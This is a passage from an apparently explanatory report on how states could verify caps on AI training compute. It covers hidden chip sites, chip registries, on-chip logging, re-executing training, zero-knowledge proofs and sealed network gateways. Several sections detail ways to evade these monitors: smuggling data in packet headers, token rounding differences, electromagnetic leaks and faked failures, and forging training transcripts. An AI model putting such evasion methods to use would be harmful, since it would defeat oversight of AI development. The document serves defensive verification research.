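The designs differ most in whom they trust. Shavit trusts the Prover's chips as long as inspectors can open some of them. Cankaya thinks researchers should largely stop trying to build processors that two rival states would both trust. In his system, each side runs the same check on its own processors, and no result leaves the secure facility unless both agree. The two sides jointly inspect only simple parts, such as the glass splitters that duplicate a signal. The draft treaty would also depend on the international body that handles its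 inspections and model files.

The deployment times are hard to compare. Cankaya's figure of weeks or months is a requirement he sets for his own design. Harack and colleagues expect that verifying rules on data centres could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and found that those most needed for checking a treaty were also the least mature. For counting operations inside the chip, he cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the feature and another four years for it to spread widely enough. That totals five and a half to eight years, so states that wanted an agreement sooner would have to begin with checks outside the chips.

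Cankaya also disputes whether a FLOP limit is useful to verify. He expects that checking only a model's total training compute, or the share of computing spent on training, would not be enough against secret development. He therefore wants records detailed enough to identify every computation a model performs. Such records would help with rules about who may use a model and for what, but a cap on training needs less detail, though still enough for the Verifier to confirm that work declared as something else wasn't training.

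### Hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the research group Existential Risk Observatory, analysed how regimes break down when limits become stricter. They start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break the agreement must be monitored. The regime then has to stop monitored chips from breaking the rules, keep newly made chips from ending up outside monitored facilities, and find the existing chips that are already outside. Three of Baker and colleagues' four subgoals concern monitored chips. The fourth, hidden chips, covers both new chips that escape monitoring and old ones that were never monitored.

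They sorted the measures in eight proposals by which of these problems each measure addresses. Seven of the eight include a registry of chip locations, and six include satellite surveillance, but only the draft treaty would gather chips into monitored facilities. Two proposals, Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan for a global "pause button" and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, have no measure for finding hidden capacity. Four proposals set caps, which range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

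The level of the cap determines how small a hidden site the Verifier has to find. The table below takes its assumptions about speed and utilisation from the worked example, and its descriptions of each site from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Hidden chips | Power | Appearance from outside | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 33 days | 8 hours |
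| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of its size | 330 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 9 years | 33 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 90 years | 330 days |

Satellites reliably detect sites only above about 10 MW. At that size, the cooling equipment makes a site recognisable, because the computers fit in roughly 2,000 square metres and cooling towers are rare on buildings that small. Among US commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest. Below 10 MW, the cooling equipment looks like that of any other business.

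The evidence for this threshold is fairly thin. It comes from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They also assume in their figures that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. If someone is, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

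Under the worked example's cap of 10^26 FLOP, satellites would find most single sites that matter, since a site of 1,000 chips would need nine years to reach the cap. Under the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP, the same site could break the limit in about a month, and it would have no distinctive feature that a satellite could see. Several small sites might also work together. Baker and colleagues note that training spread over many small clusters is becoming more successful, which weakens inspections based on satellite images.

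Electricity records have a similar weakness. A power company can notice a load of 10 MW, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners draw as much. A load of 0.1 MW is typical of millions of businesses in the United States alone. A state could also generate the power on site and keep it out of the utility's records.

Human sources are the main alternative to physical signs. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers credited and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Any of them could report a violation. But a secret project would use as few people as possible and vet them carefully, and it may need fewer still as AI takes over more engineering work. Koopmanschap and Barten add that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Human sources are therefore likely to become less useful around the point where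 satellites stop being effective.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the first of the three problems to become unmanageable as caps fall. They are much more optimistic about the other two. For monitored chips, this is partly because the operator can always cut the power if other checks fail. But a government that needs its data centres is unlikely to accept frequent shutdowns, so this guarantee may be hard to use. Their analysis also leaves out legal and political obstacles, and how China and the United States would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

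### How many chips are already out of sight

Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, to estimate how many AI chips are unaccounted for today. Epoch counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

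Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has identified the facilities that house only 15% of the chips, or about 3 million. It was looking for large data centres it could confirm from public sources, and an inspectorate with legal powers would find many more. Even so, the gap between the 78% of chips with a known owner and the 15% in a known facility gives some idea of how much work a registry would need at the start of an agreement.

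The million missing chips also roughly cap the size of the largest hidden cluster. A single site of that size would draw about 1,000 MW, which would be very hard to conceal. The chips would be easier to hide in 1,000 buildings of 1,000 chips each, but a Prover would then have to make the sites work together and keep everyone involved quiet.

### What a chip registry has to supply

Attestation can't close this gap, because a report covers only the chip that signed it. Suppose all 100,000 accelerators at the worked-example site send perfect reports every day, while the Prover has another 10,000 in a building it never declared. The reports would look the same with or without the second building. The Verifier can notice a missing report only if it expected one, so it needs a list of chips that doesn't depend on the chips' own reports.

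Locked chips would be a partial exception. Baker and colleagues describe chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a licence, which the Verifier could make conditional on compliance. An undeclared data centre full of such chips would soon be useless. But chips without the lock are already in use around the world, so the Verifier would still have to find the factories and the older clusters. For this reason, Baker and colleagues consider locked chips only partly independent of other ways of finding hidden computing.

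The registry's most important number is the total made. With it, the Verifier can draw up a balance much like the one for nuclear material:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips destroyed − chips found where the registry lists them.

New chips are easier to track because only a few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins an AI processor to its memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. A Verifier could check the packaging plant's figures against the memory makers' shipments. If this tracking works, the Verifier only has to search for hidden chips made before the agreement.

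Each chip also needs an identity that is hard to copy, or the Prover could show inspectors the same chip at two sites. If the chips will sign attestations, the factory should record each chip's public key with its serial number so that the Verifier can match a report to a registry entry. Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from manufacture to destruction, with inspections of random samples and possibly cameras. The record of destruction matters because a chip its owner has listed as scrapped might still be running.

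Inspectors can catch false entries by checking a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose the registry listed all 20.2 million chips, but 10,000 of them were not at their listed locations. By the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors would need to look for only about 4,650 chips to have a 90% chance of choosing at least one of the 10,000. If 1,000 chips were not at their listed locations, they would need to look for about 46,000. Inspectors can't sample chips that are not on the list, so only the production count can reveal missing entries.

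The count has to be very accurate. Ten thousand chips, enough to break the worked example's cap in 11 months, are only 0.05% of the chips Epoch counted. An error of 1% would leave 202,000 chips unaccounted for, about twice as many as the worked-example site holds. Sales records may help with chips already sold, and Baker and colleagues think Verifiers could confirm the locations and owners of many of them after the fact. Until then, many chips will be unaccounted for, and Verifiers will need other evidence to tell whether anyone has gathered enough of them in one place to break the cap.

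A registry that the Prover keeps is another declaration the Verifier has to check. This is especially a problem when the Prover has chip factories on its own territory, because the production count would come from the Prover itself. The Verifier would need its own inspectors at those factories, or records from foreign suppliers of equipment and memory to compare with the count.

The registry could exempt small owners, as Baker and colleagues suggest, to avoid intruding on universities and small businesses. A larger exemption would make it easier for a state to build up a hidden stock. If anyone could keep 100 chips unregistered, 100 cooperating owners could hold 10,000 unregistered chips. The draft treaty starts monitoring at the computing power of 16 H100 chips, so the same total would take at least 625 owners, and a secret shared by that many is harder to keep.

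## Checks made by cryptographic proofs and by the chips themselves

A registry can show the Verifier where a chip is, but not what the chip computed. Most proposals for recording a chip's computation derive from a scheme Shavit published in 2023, in which chips log traces of their work and inspectors later compare the traces with the Prover's account. For example, suppose the Prover declares a training run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP at the worked-example site, under the cap of 10^26. The run would take about 53 days on half of the accelerators.

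### What the chip records

The chain starts with *secure boot*, in which a chip checks the digital signature on its firmware and operating system each time it starts, and loads them only if the signature is valid. Under an agreement, the approved software would include the code that keeps records for the Verifier. Secure boot proves only that the software carries an approved signature, so the Verifier has to assume that the software does what its developers claim, that nobody has stolen the signing key, which the chip's maker usually holds, and that the Prover has not altered the chip. The chip must also be unable to load older signed versions that keep no records. Since a Prover could install the recording version just before an inspection, Shavit suggests having chips attest to their software well in advance.

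The assumption about the chip is the weakest. Baker and colleagues point out that a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security component in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of such features. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100 chips, roughly what NVIDIA shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost about $120 billion. iPhones give some hope, since the publicly known ways around their secure boot now work only on phones that haven't been updated for several years.

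During the run, the recording software takes *weight snapshots*. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds part of the weights, and these change with every training step. At random moments, the software pauses the chip, copies its part of the weights to the Prover's own storage and computes a hash of the copy. The hash stays in protected memory on the chip or is signed and sent to a server that the Verifier trusts. The moments are random because a Prover that knew them in advance could put other weights in memory just before each one. Shavit's example rate is one snapshot per chip every ten days, which would give about 265,000 over this run.

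Each hash proves that a chip's memory held a particular set of numbers at a particular time, but not that those numbers were the weights, because training programs keep weights in different places. Shavit proposes logging the program as well, or having a trusted server check and sign each program before it runs. Pausing chips to take snapshots also slows training. Across 50,000 chips, a pause would occur every 17 seconds, and if each held up the whole run for a second, the run would lose about 6% of its time. Less frequent snapshots would waste less time, but inspectors would then have to examine more chips to find a useful one. At the example rate, Shavit calculates that inspecting about 60 chips a year out of a Prover's 100,000 would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP within 30 days of its end.

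AI accelerators also run climate models and other scientific work. Shavit knew of no straightforward on-chip way to distinguish this work from training, so he exempts some chips from logging. His scheme can show only that the chips the Prover lets the Verifier monitor did no forbidden training.

Baker and colleagues propose a fuller record, the *workload certificate*. When the Prover loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be. The system software checks these claims against the code and the data moving through the chip. The chip then signs a statement, for example that a certain model came from certain code and data. The signature proves that the holder of the chip's key issued the statement, but the Verifier still has to rule out a certificate copied from another machine. Whether the statement is true depends on the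 software's checks, and nobody yet knows how to make these reliable when the Prover disguises its weights or data. Developers have released a limited version as open-source software.

### Re-running parts of the training

The Prover keeps a *training transcript* for the Verifier to compare with these records. It contains the settings, the random seed, the training data in the order it was used, and full checkpoints at intervals. At first, the Verifier receives only hashes of these, which fix the transcript before the Prover learns which parts the Verifier will test. When inspectors find a snapshot on a chip, the Prover has to identify the transcript it belongs to.

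The test runs in a *trusted cluster*, a small set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks today's confidential computing would probably be good enough for commercial models but risky to rely on against a great power.

The Verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, and the cluster repeats the declared training between them. The result rarely matches the later checkpoint exactly, because chips can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, so the Verifier has to accept a small difference. Shavit took this method from *proof of learning*, which Jia and colleagues devised in 2021 to help developers prove that they had trained a model.

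Even with sampling, verification takes considerable computation or storage. If the Prover saved a checkpoint every hour, the 53-day run would have about 1,270 segments of 50,000 accelerator-hours each. A trusted cluster of 1,000 accelerators would need 50 hours to repeat one segment and about two months to repeat 30. With a checkpoint every five minutes, repeating a segment would take only about four hours, but the Prover would have to store about 15,000 checkpoints, or 76 petabytes at an assumed 5 terabytes each.

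A sample of thirty hourly segments would have about a 96% chance of exposing a transcript in which a tenth of the segments were false, but it would rarely catch a single false segment. For example, if the Prover presented the records of two different runs as one, only the segment where they meet would fail, and the sample would include it about 2% of the time. Baker and colleagues recommend also running a test that needs little computation on every segment, such as a search for sudden jumps in the weights.

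A more basic problem is that a transcript can pass re-execution without being the model's true history. Re-execution shows that the declared steps lead from one checkpoint to the next, but the Prover may have invented those steps afterwards. Shavit defines a *proof of training transcript* as a procedure that would accept only the original history, or one very close to it, and leaves finding one as an open problem. This is harder than proof of learning, where the forger doesn't know how the model was trained, because the Prover knows the true history and may be willing to spend more on a false one than the original run cost. Researchers have already published ways to fool the original proof-of-learning test.

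The partial answer so far is to add conditions that an invented history would find hard to meet:

- The starting weights and the order of the data must come from a random process that the Verifier can repeat.
- Each checkpoint should show signs of having memorised the data it saw most recently.
- The declared code must have the structure of ordinary training.
- Chips could log a hash of the settings and data before training starts, when even the Prover can't know what the weights will become.

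Choi and colleagues tested some of these conditions in 2023, though only in a small number of experiments. Reinforcement learning, now a standard stage in training large models, fits them badly because it produces much of its data during training, so nobody can shuffle or commit to that data beforehand. The Verifier has a lasting advantage because the Prover must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests the Verifier will use. If the records remain in storage, the Verifier can also apply tests invented years later.

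### Making certificates complete

A Prover could hide a run by withholding its certificates, even if every certificate it submits is genuine. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to reveal omissions. For example, a chip could contain a counter that only goes up, adding one for each certificate. If the counter stands at 412 and the Prover has handed over 411 certificates, one is missing. The Verifier would send a new random number with each request for the count and require it in the signed reply, so the Prover could not answer with an old reading.

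Chips could also hold the certificates in ordinary memory, which loses its contents when the power fails. The Verifier could give each chip a password at start-up, and a chip that can still return the password has stayed on. Another option is to record the chip-hours behind each certificate. The 100,000 accelerators have 2.4 million chip-hours a day, so if certificates covered 2.2 million, the Prover would have to explain the other 200,000. This check requires independent evidence of how long the chips were running.

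Most of these methods work only while the approved software is running. A job that ran under other software would leave the certificate counter unchanged. A second hardware counter could close this gap by recording every clock cycle in which the chip runs without approved software, or an update could remove the option to turn off secure boot. Manufacturers have tried such updates before, and some had flaws that attackers could exploit. Chips that follow the rules might also work alongside machines that keep no records. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that each chip confirm the others in its cluster are running the required software before working with them.

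### Chips that need a licence to run

The most forceful way to make certificates complete is to use *compliance-locked* chips, the licensed chips that could also disable hidden sites. The Verifier would renew each licence only after receiving the chip's certificates.

The length of the licence determines how much computing a site can still do after the Verifier stops renewing it. With 30-day licences, the whole worked-example site could still do 9 × 10^25 FLOP, almost enough to reach the cap. With 7-day licences it could do only 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but it would need about 14,000 renewals a day, and any fault in the system would soon shut down lawful work.

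Locks also need stronger hardware than certificates do. With certificates, tampering only has to leave visible damage, because inspectors can examine a sample of the chips. Inspectors will never see a chip in a hidden building, so its lock has to resist attack by itself. Ansari describes a design by Petrie that spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. Together the blocks would occupy less than 1% of an H100, but nobody has built a working prototype of this kind of on-chip metering. The H100's existing arithmetic counters would be a cheaper starting point. However, they were designed for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined opponent.

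The greatest risk of letting the Verifier grant licences is that it could switch off the Prover's data centres, or threaten to, during an unrelated dispute. One safeguard is to require several parties to approve any shutdown. Baker and colleagues also suggest letting a known group of the Prover's own chips issue the licences while the Verifier monitors all communication with them. The Verifier would then see every renewal but couldn't refuse one. An attacker could still sabotage the licensing chips, so the Prover would need spares in a secure place. States that won't accept a foreign off-switch may prefer this version, although it removes the Verifier's ability to stop a violation.

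### Zero-knowledge proofs in place of re-execution

Re-execution requires a cluster that both sides trust with the Prover's secrets. A *zero-knowledge proof* would remove that requirement. It lets the Prover show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data used in it. For an AI model, the Prover first commits to the weights. It then writes the model's calculation as many equations between whole numbers, commits to the intermediate values as well, and answers questions about them at random points. If any equation is false, the answers will almost certainly contradict one another. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system in which a false claim has about a 1 in 10^31 chance of getting through.

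Cryptographic proofs are slow to produce. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. According to *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024), the input for such a proof is 2,048 tokens long, or roughly 1,500 words. Nobody could prove all of a data centre's work at that speed, but a Verifier needs only a random sample, as in Cankaya's tap-based system. One GPU can make about 108 proofs a day, so 100 GPUs, a thousandth of those at the worked-example site, can make about 11,000. If none of a day's proofs fail, the Verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of the site's records are false.

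The calculation leaves out the 986 seconds that zkLLM needs to create its commitments. The Prover could reuse a commitment to the weights while the model stayed the same. If the Prover had to repeat the whole step for every proof, the same GPUs would make about 4,800 proofs a day, and the ceiling would rise to 0.06%. The ceiling is also a percentage of records, which can differ greatly in size. The Verifier should therefore choose records in proportion to the computing they claim, so that one large false record is as likely to be chosen as many small ones with the same total. With that correction, 0.028% of the site's daily work would be about 8.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is negligible beside the cap.

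Proving has become considerably faster since 2024. Solberg proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, while zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long per parameter and token. At rental prices, each Solberg proof costs about 6 cents. FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic, takes 58.8 seconds to prove the next token after a 1,024-token prompt on Llama 4, according to *Maverick* (2026). Solberg's reported rate for large batches is higher and works out at about 9 seconds per prompt. The table applies the same arithmetic to the single-proof times, although they come from different GPUs.

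| System | Model size | One proof covers | Time per proof | Proofs per day on 100 GPUs | False share a clean day rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | 803 s | 11,000 | Above 0.028% |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 93,000 | Above 0.003% |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 1 token after a 1,024-token prompt | 58.8 s | 147,000 | Above 0.002% |

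The rows in the table don't offer the same assurance. By default, FlashProve checks a single token, whereas Solberg's proof covers a whole reply, including the model's random choices in writing it. FlashProve hides the model's weights, but Solberg's proof is not zero-knowledge and reveals a little about the model each time. He estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a secret model's weights. At the rate in the table, a rival would have enough of them in under six hours, so in its present form Solberg's system suits only models whose weights are already public.

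Provers would also have to change how they run their models. Proof systems work with exact whole numbers, while data centres use rounded decimals whose last digits vary from run to run. The proof therefore covers only a whole-number version of the model, which the data centre has to serve to its users. In Solberg's test on a 32-billion-parameter model, the whole-number version chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. On two newer models, its scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic were within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. A developer might accept that loss in an audited service, but probably not without pressure.

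Faster methods exist, but they provide less assurance. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that commits to a model's whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a 7-billion-parameter model. The faster method replaces zkLLM's cryptographic assumptions with weaker ones about how well a model's internal values can be told apart. Each proof also reveals some of those values and some of the weights, which a rival could collect.

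All these figures are for proofs of inference, which can help confirm that work declared as answering customers' questions really was that, but don't show how much computing went into training a model. For every training step, a proof must also cover the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight, and the update itself. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition network. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove.

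Proving only random moments of a training run, as with inference, would reduce the computation needed, but not by enough for large models. Solberg's proofs of inference take 41 to 50 times as long as the inference itself. On the optimistic assumption that training is no harder to prove, one second of the example run on 50,000 accelerators would need about 2.3 million GPU-seconds to prove. A hundred GPUs could then prove about four seconds of training a day.

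Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving a property of the finished model. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves the model's score on them. Their prototype needs 131 seconds for the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model, and checking the proof takes less than half a second. This could help verify a rule about what models can do, but it can't verify a limit on the computing used in training, because two models with the same score may have needed very different amounts.

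### The limit of checking declarations

Like re-execution, proofs can test only what the Prover declares. If the worked-example site used a tenth of its accelerators for a secret run and declared the rest of its work truthfully, every proof would pass. More proofs would lower the share of declared records that could be false, but they would not reveal the secret run.

Declarations can also give a false total even when each one is true. If the Prover submits the same customer answer a thousand times, each copy will pass, and the records will appear to account for chips that were doing something else. Baker and colleagues suggest searching for near-duplicates and asking the Prover to reproduce intermediate values as well as final answers.

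Snapshots and certificate counters cover more than proofs, because the chip records its work whether or not the Prover declares it. If an inspector finds a snapshot and the Prover can't supply a matching transcript, the Verifier has grounds to investigate. But this works only on monitored chips whose secure boot is intact, so mathematically strong proofs can't make up for a weakness in the chip. This is one reason Baker and colleagues also propose measuring the chips with separate devices.

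## Checks made by devices outside the chips

A network tap copies the light in a fibre whether or not the chip at the far end runs the approved firmware, so it can keep working after a chip's own security has failed. Devices outside the chips can also monitor chips already in use. Cankaya wants his 2026 system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. A tap can also be much simpler than an accelerator, which depends on a large stack of software that few outsiders can examine. The tap can be a fixed circuit that hashes whatever passes without interpreting the contents, so its trusted computing base is very small.

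Similar devices already work where people have reasons to cheat. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, used 60 of them to capture and timestamp trading traffic, and financial regulators rely on such records.

A network tap doesn't record the computation inside the machines, so designers draw a boundary around a group of them, monitor every link that crosses it, and require the Prover to account for the traffic.

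### The gateway at the boundary

The most detailed design for such a boundary is the *Secure Gateway Device*, which Cankaya and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Customers' data reaches a data centre encrypted, and the operator often decrypts it at the entrance. The gateway sits just behind that point, where it can hash readable text, and all traffic in both directions has to pass through it. If the site also encrypts its internal traffic, the gateway hashes the encrypted version, and the Prover keeps the keys so that a checking facility can decrypt the records later.

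When a customer sends a question to the worked-example site, the answer leaves as a stream of *packets*, small units of data that each have a header containing an address and other bookkeeping. Some header fields can hold almost any value, so a Prover could use them to smuggle out the results of undeclared work. At 1,000 connections per second, even one free bit per connection could carry about 10 megabytes a day. Re-execution wouldn't expose the smuggled data, because it reproduces the answer and not the header. The gateway therefore contains an *active warden*, a component that overwrites every free field with a random number. The warden keeps a table of its changes so that replies still reach the right customer.

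Whoever chose the random numbers could hide a message in them, so the two sides choose them together. Each side's number generator commits to a value, both sides reveal their values, and the gateway combines the two. Neither side can steer the result, because each fixed its value before learning the other's. The two sides prepare the numbers in bulk to avoid delaying traffic, and both can check from the outgoing packets that the warden used the right ones. The gaps between packets could also carry a code, so the gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

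The gateway then hashes the contents of a group of packets and sends the hash to the Verifier over a separate fibre. The hash processor belongs to the Verifier but handles the Prover's plaintext, so the design includes an optical splitter, made by fusing the glass cores of two fibres, that gives the Prover a copy of the signal. The Prover recomputes each hash from its own record of the traffic and compares the result with the hash that was sent. It also re-sends the hashes through its own equipment at regular intervals so that their timing carries no extra information. A second splitter lets the Verifier confirm that the hashes arrived unaltered. Either side can inspect the splitters under a microscope.

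The Prover and Verifier also have to agree on how many packets go into each hash. If the number is 150 and two answers fill 120 and 70 packets, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 packets of the second. The Prover then needs an index to find the right records when the Verifier asks for them. Larger groups leave fewer hashes to store, but each challenge requires more re-execution.

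Hashing packets in very small groups would put the Prover's secrets at risk. Nobody can reverse a hash, but the Verifier could hash likely texts and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could recover, within a month, any meaningful passage shorter than about seven tokens. They recommend sending at least ten tokens per message or hashing about 100 packets together.

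### How the two sides check a record

A matching hash shows only that the Prover still has the data that crossed the boundary. To find out whether the declared work produced that data, Cankaya adds a sealed evaluation room in what he calls a reference architecture. The room is inside the Prover's own data centre, so confidential records never leave the building, even in encrypted form. A challenge takes six steps:

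1. The Verifier picks hashes at random and sends them into the room over a *data diode*, a link that carries signals in one direction only.
2. The Prover supplies the matching records, the settings needed to repeat the computation, and a *manifest*, its list of claims about what each record was.
3. Each side's own computer reassembles the records, hashes them and compares the results with the original hashes.
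4. Each side re-executes the declared computation and checks whether it gives the recorded output.
5. Each side screens the work against the agreement's rules, for example to confirm that it was inference and not training.
6. The computers compare their verdicts, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. If nothing is wrong, the result can be as short as a list of the hashes that passed.

The fourth step needs a fast machine, and fast machines are too complex for either side to be sure of. Cankaya's solution divides the work between two machines. A small, simple computer that one side has built for itself sends the declared inputs to an ordinary AI accelerator but withholds the Prover's declared output. The accelerator does the computation, and the small computer compares the result with the declared output. An accelerator secretly modified to approve false records would have no expected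 answer to copy, so it could pass the check only by doing the computation correctly.

Withholding the answer doesn't stop a modified accelerator from leaking the Prover's model weights. Protection against leaks depends on the sealed room and on the Prover's copy of everything that leaves it. Even a few leaked bits could matter, because the Verifier's machines work directly on weights and customer data. However, the room may need to hold only three server racks, which are much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

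Cankaya recommends at least three small clusters: one that the Prover trusts, one that the Verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. They should come from different suppliers and share as little code as possible, to reduce the risk that one flaw affects all three. Because all verdicts must agree, either side can block a result by making its own cluster fail. Each deliberate failure can also leak one bit of information to the Verifier, so the two sides need to agree in advance on how many failures they will tolerate.

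A challenge can go wrong in three ways. If the Prover can't supply data that matches a hash, it has failed outright. If re-execution gives a different output, the declaration may be false or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the clusters disagree with one another, nothing leaves the room and both sides investigate.

Another design, from *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, leaves open who should do the recomputation. The Prover could do it in an enclosure that the Verifier controls, the Verifier could do it in one that the Prover controls, or a zero-knowledge proof could replace both arrangements. In each case, the Verifier measures how well a permitted computation predicts the site's output, since only the unpredicted part can carry the results of hidden work.

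### Outputs that don't repeat exactly

The most serious objection to these designs is that a Prover can hide messages in that unpredicted part. Rounding makes inference, like training, vary slightly from run to run, and the Prover can hide them in any differences that the Verifier tolerates.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much data could leak this way. A model that chooses from about 150,000 possible tokens could hide up to 17 bits in each one if nobody checked. With re-execution, less than 0.5% of that remains, or roughly 0.1 bit per token. But a cluster of 200,000 accelerators serving customers at full speed produces 400 million tokens per second, so the hidden channel could still carry 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

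The worked-example site is half that size, so the same transfer would take about 4.6 days. If a tenth of its accelerators worked on a secret run, the run would need 330 days to reach the cap, and the finished model could be out of the building within a week. This is a worst case, because it assumes the Prover controls every output and the site runs at full capacity. Even so, the current gateway might delay the removal of a forbidden model by only a few days. Cankaya and colleagues accept that this channel is far larger than any other that remains.

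One solution is to make the outputs repeat exactly, which would leave no differences to tolerate. Cankaya argues that inference is usually repeatable if the Prover records five things: the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions, and the *batch size*, which is the number of requests that the chips process together. Only the batch size, a single number, changes while the system runs. The evaluation room can then repeat the arithmetic on the same type of chip or imitate that chip in software. Cankaya has demonstrated the software method on a model with 4 billion parameters, although he hasn't optimised it for speed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, has published software whose outputs don't depend on the batch, reportedly with little loss of performance.

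This is a fairly strong reply for inference, but the operator would have to test the whole system again after every update, because a single component that behaves unpredictably can break exact repetition. Training is even harder to repeat exactly, because each step depends on the state left by the previous steps. A Verifier of a training limit could therefore first use exact re-execution to confirm that work declared as customer service was customer service, and check the declared training runs through their transcripts.

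### Messages that bypass the gateway

The gateway is useful only if no data leaves the site by another route. A Prover that controls the building could try to send data out through the radio waves, sound and heat that computers give off, or through the small fluctuations they cause on power lines. Cankaya and colleagues state that their design depends on closing these routes, but they leave the problem to others.

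Cankaya replies that the Verifier doesn't need to close the routes completely, and proposes limiting them to below about a kilobit per second. At a kilobit per second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. The Verifier could install sensors for radio and sound, jam suspicious frequencies and filter the power lines. Suitable equipment isn't yet available in large numbers. The power filters in today's high-security facilities are made in small numbers and mostly assembled and tested by hand. Those facilities aim for almost no leakage, which is a stricter and more expensive goal than Cankaya's.

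The Prover could also signal by faking connection failures at chosen moments. Real hardware fails about once in 50,000 accelerator-hours, according to figures from Meta's training of Llama 3, so the worked-example site should expect about 48 failures a day. If each could carry 13 bits, together they would carry about 600 bits a day. The Verifier can look for an unusual number of failures in the records that the gateway has already hashed.

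A low limit on outgoing data is much better at keeping a model in the building than at keeping small results there. The Prover could train a forbidden model, leave it in the building and send out only short conclusions. The two designs also do little to restrict hidden messages in incoming traffic, because customers' questions can contain anything. Cankaya and colleagues therefore consider other checks on how the chips' time is used necessary, including taps between accelerators and comparisons of declared work with the site's capacity.

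To close the physical routes, the Verifier in Cankaya's plan also continuously monitors who enters the building, which devices they touch, the cables of its own equipment and the outer perimeter. Its sensors report only alarms. Inspectors also take randomly chosen splitters and other optical parts to a laboratory. Cankaya requires physical monitoring because he doesn't expect seals and other anti-tampering technology to withstand a highly capable state in the foreseeable future.

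The off-chip designs therefore replace trust in chips with trust in guards, sensors and the installation work. A Prover could also build a replica of the whole system and practise attacks on it in secret. Cankaya replies that each attack on the real site would still have to defeat all the defences at once. This argument depends on the defences being independent, but the same guards protect the taps, the splitters and the evaluation room, so corrupt guards could weaken all three. Cankaya proposes that each team's members come from different backgrounds and watch one another.

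### What the records cost to keep

The Prover has to store everything behind the hashes for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya and colleagues calculate an upper limit for a site the size of the worked example. It has 100,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, and each token travels in its own 200-byte message. A year of such traffic comes to

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10^18 bytes,

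or 1,260 petabytes. That would fill 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each, which would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The Verifier would need another 200 petabytes for the hashes if it kept one for every packet, but only 2 petabytes if each hash covered 100 packets. Compression and more efficient messages could reduce the total by several orders of magnitude.

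The estimate covers only the drives, not the servers that hold them or any backups. An honest Prover would need backups, because it fails a challenge if it has lost the requested record. If broken drives destroyed 1% of its records, 100 random challenges would have a 63% chance of including at least one missing record. Even so, storage is the easiest of these objections to answer, since a few extra copies would still cost little compared with 100,000 accelerators.

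### Taps between accelerators

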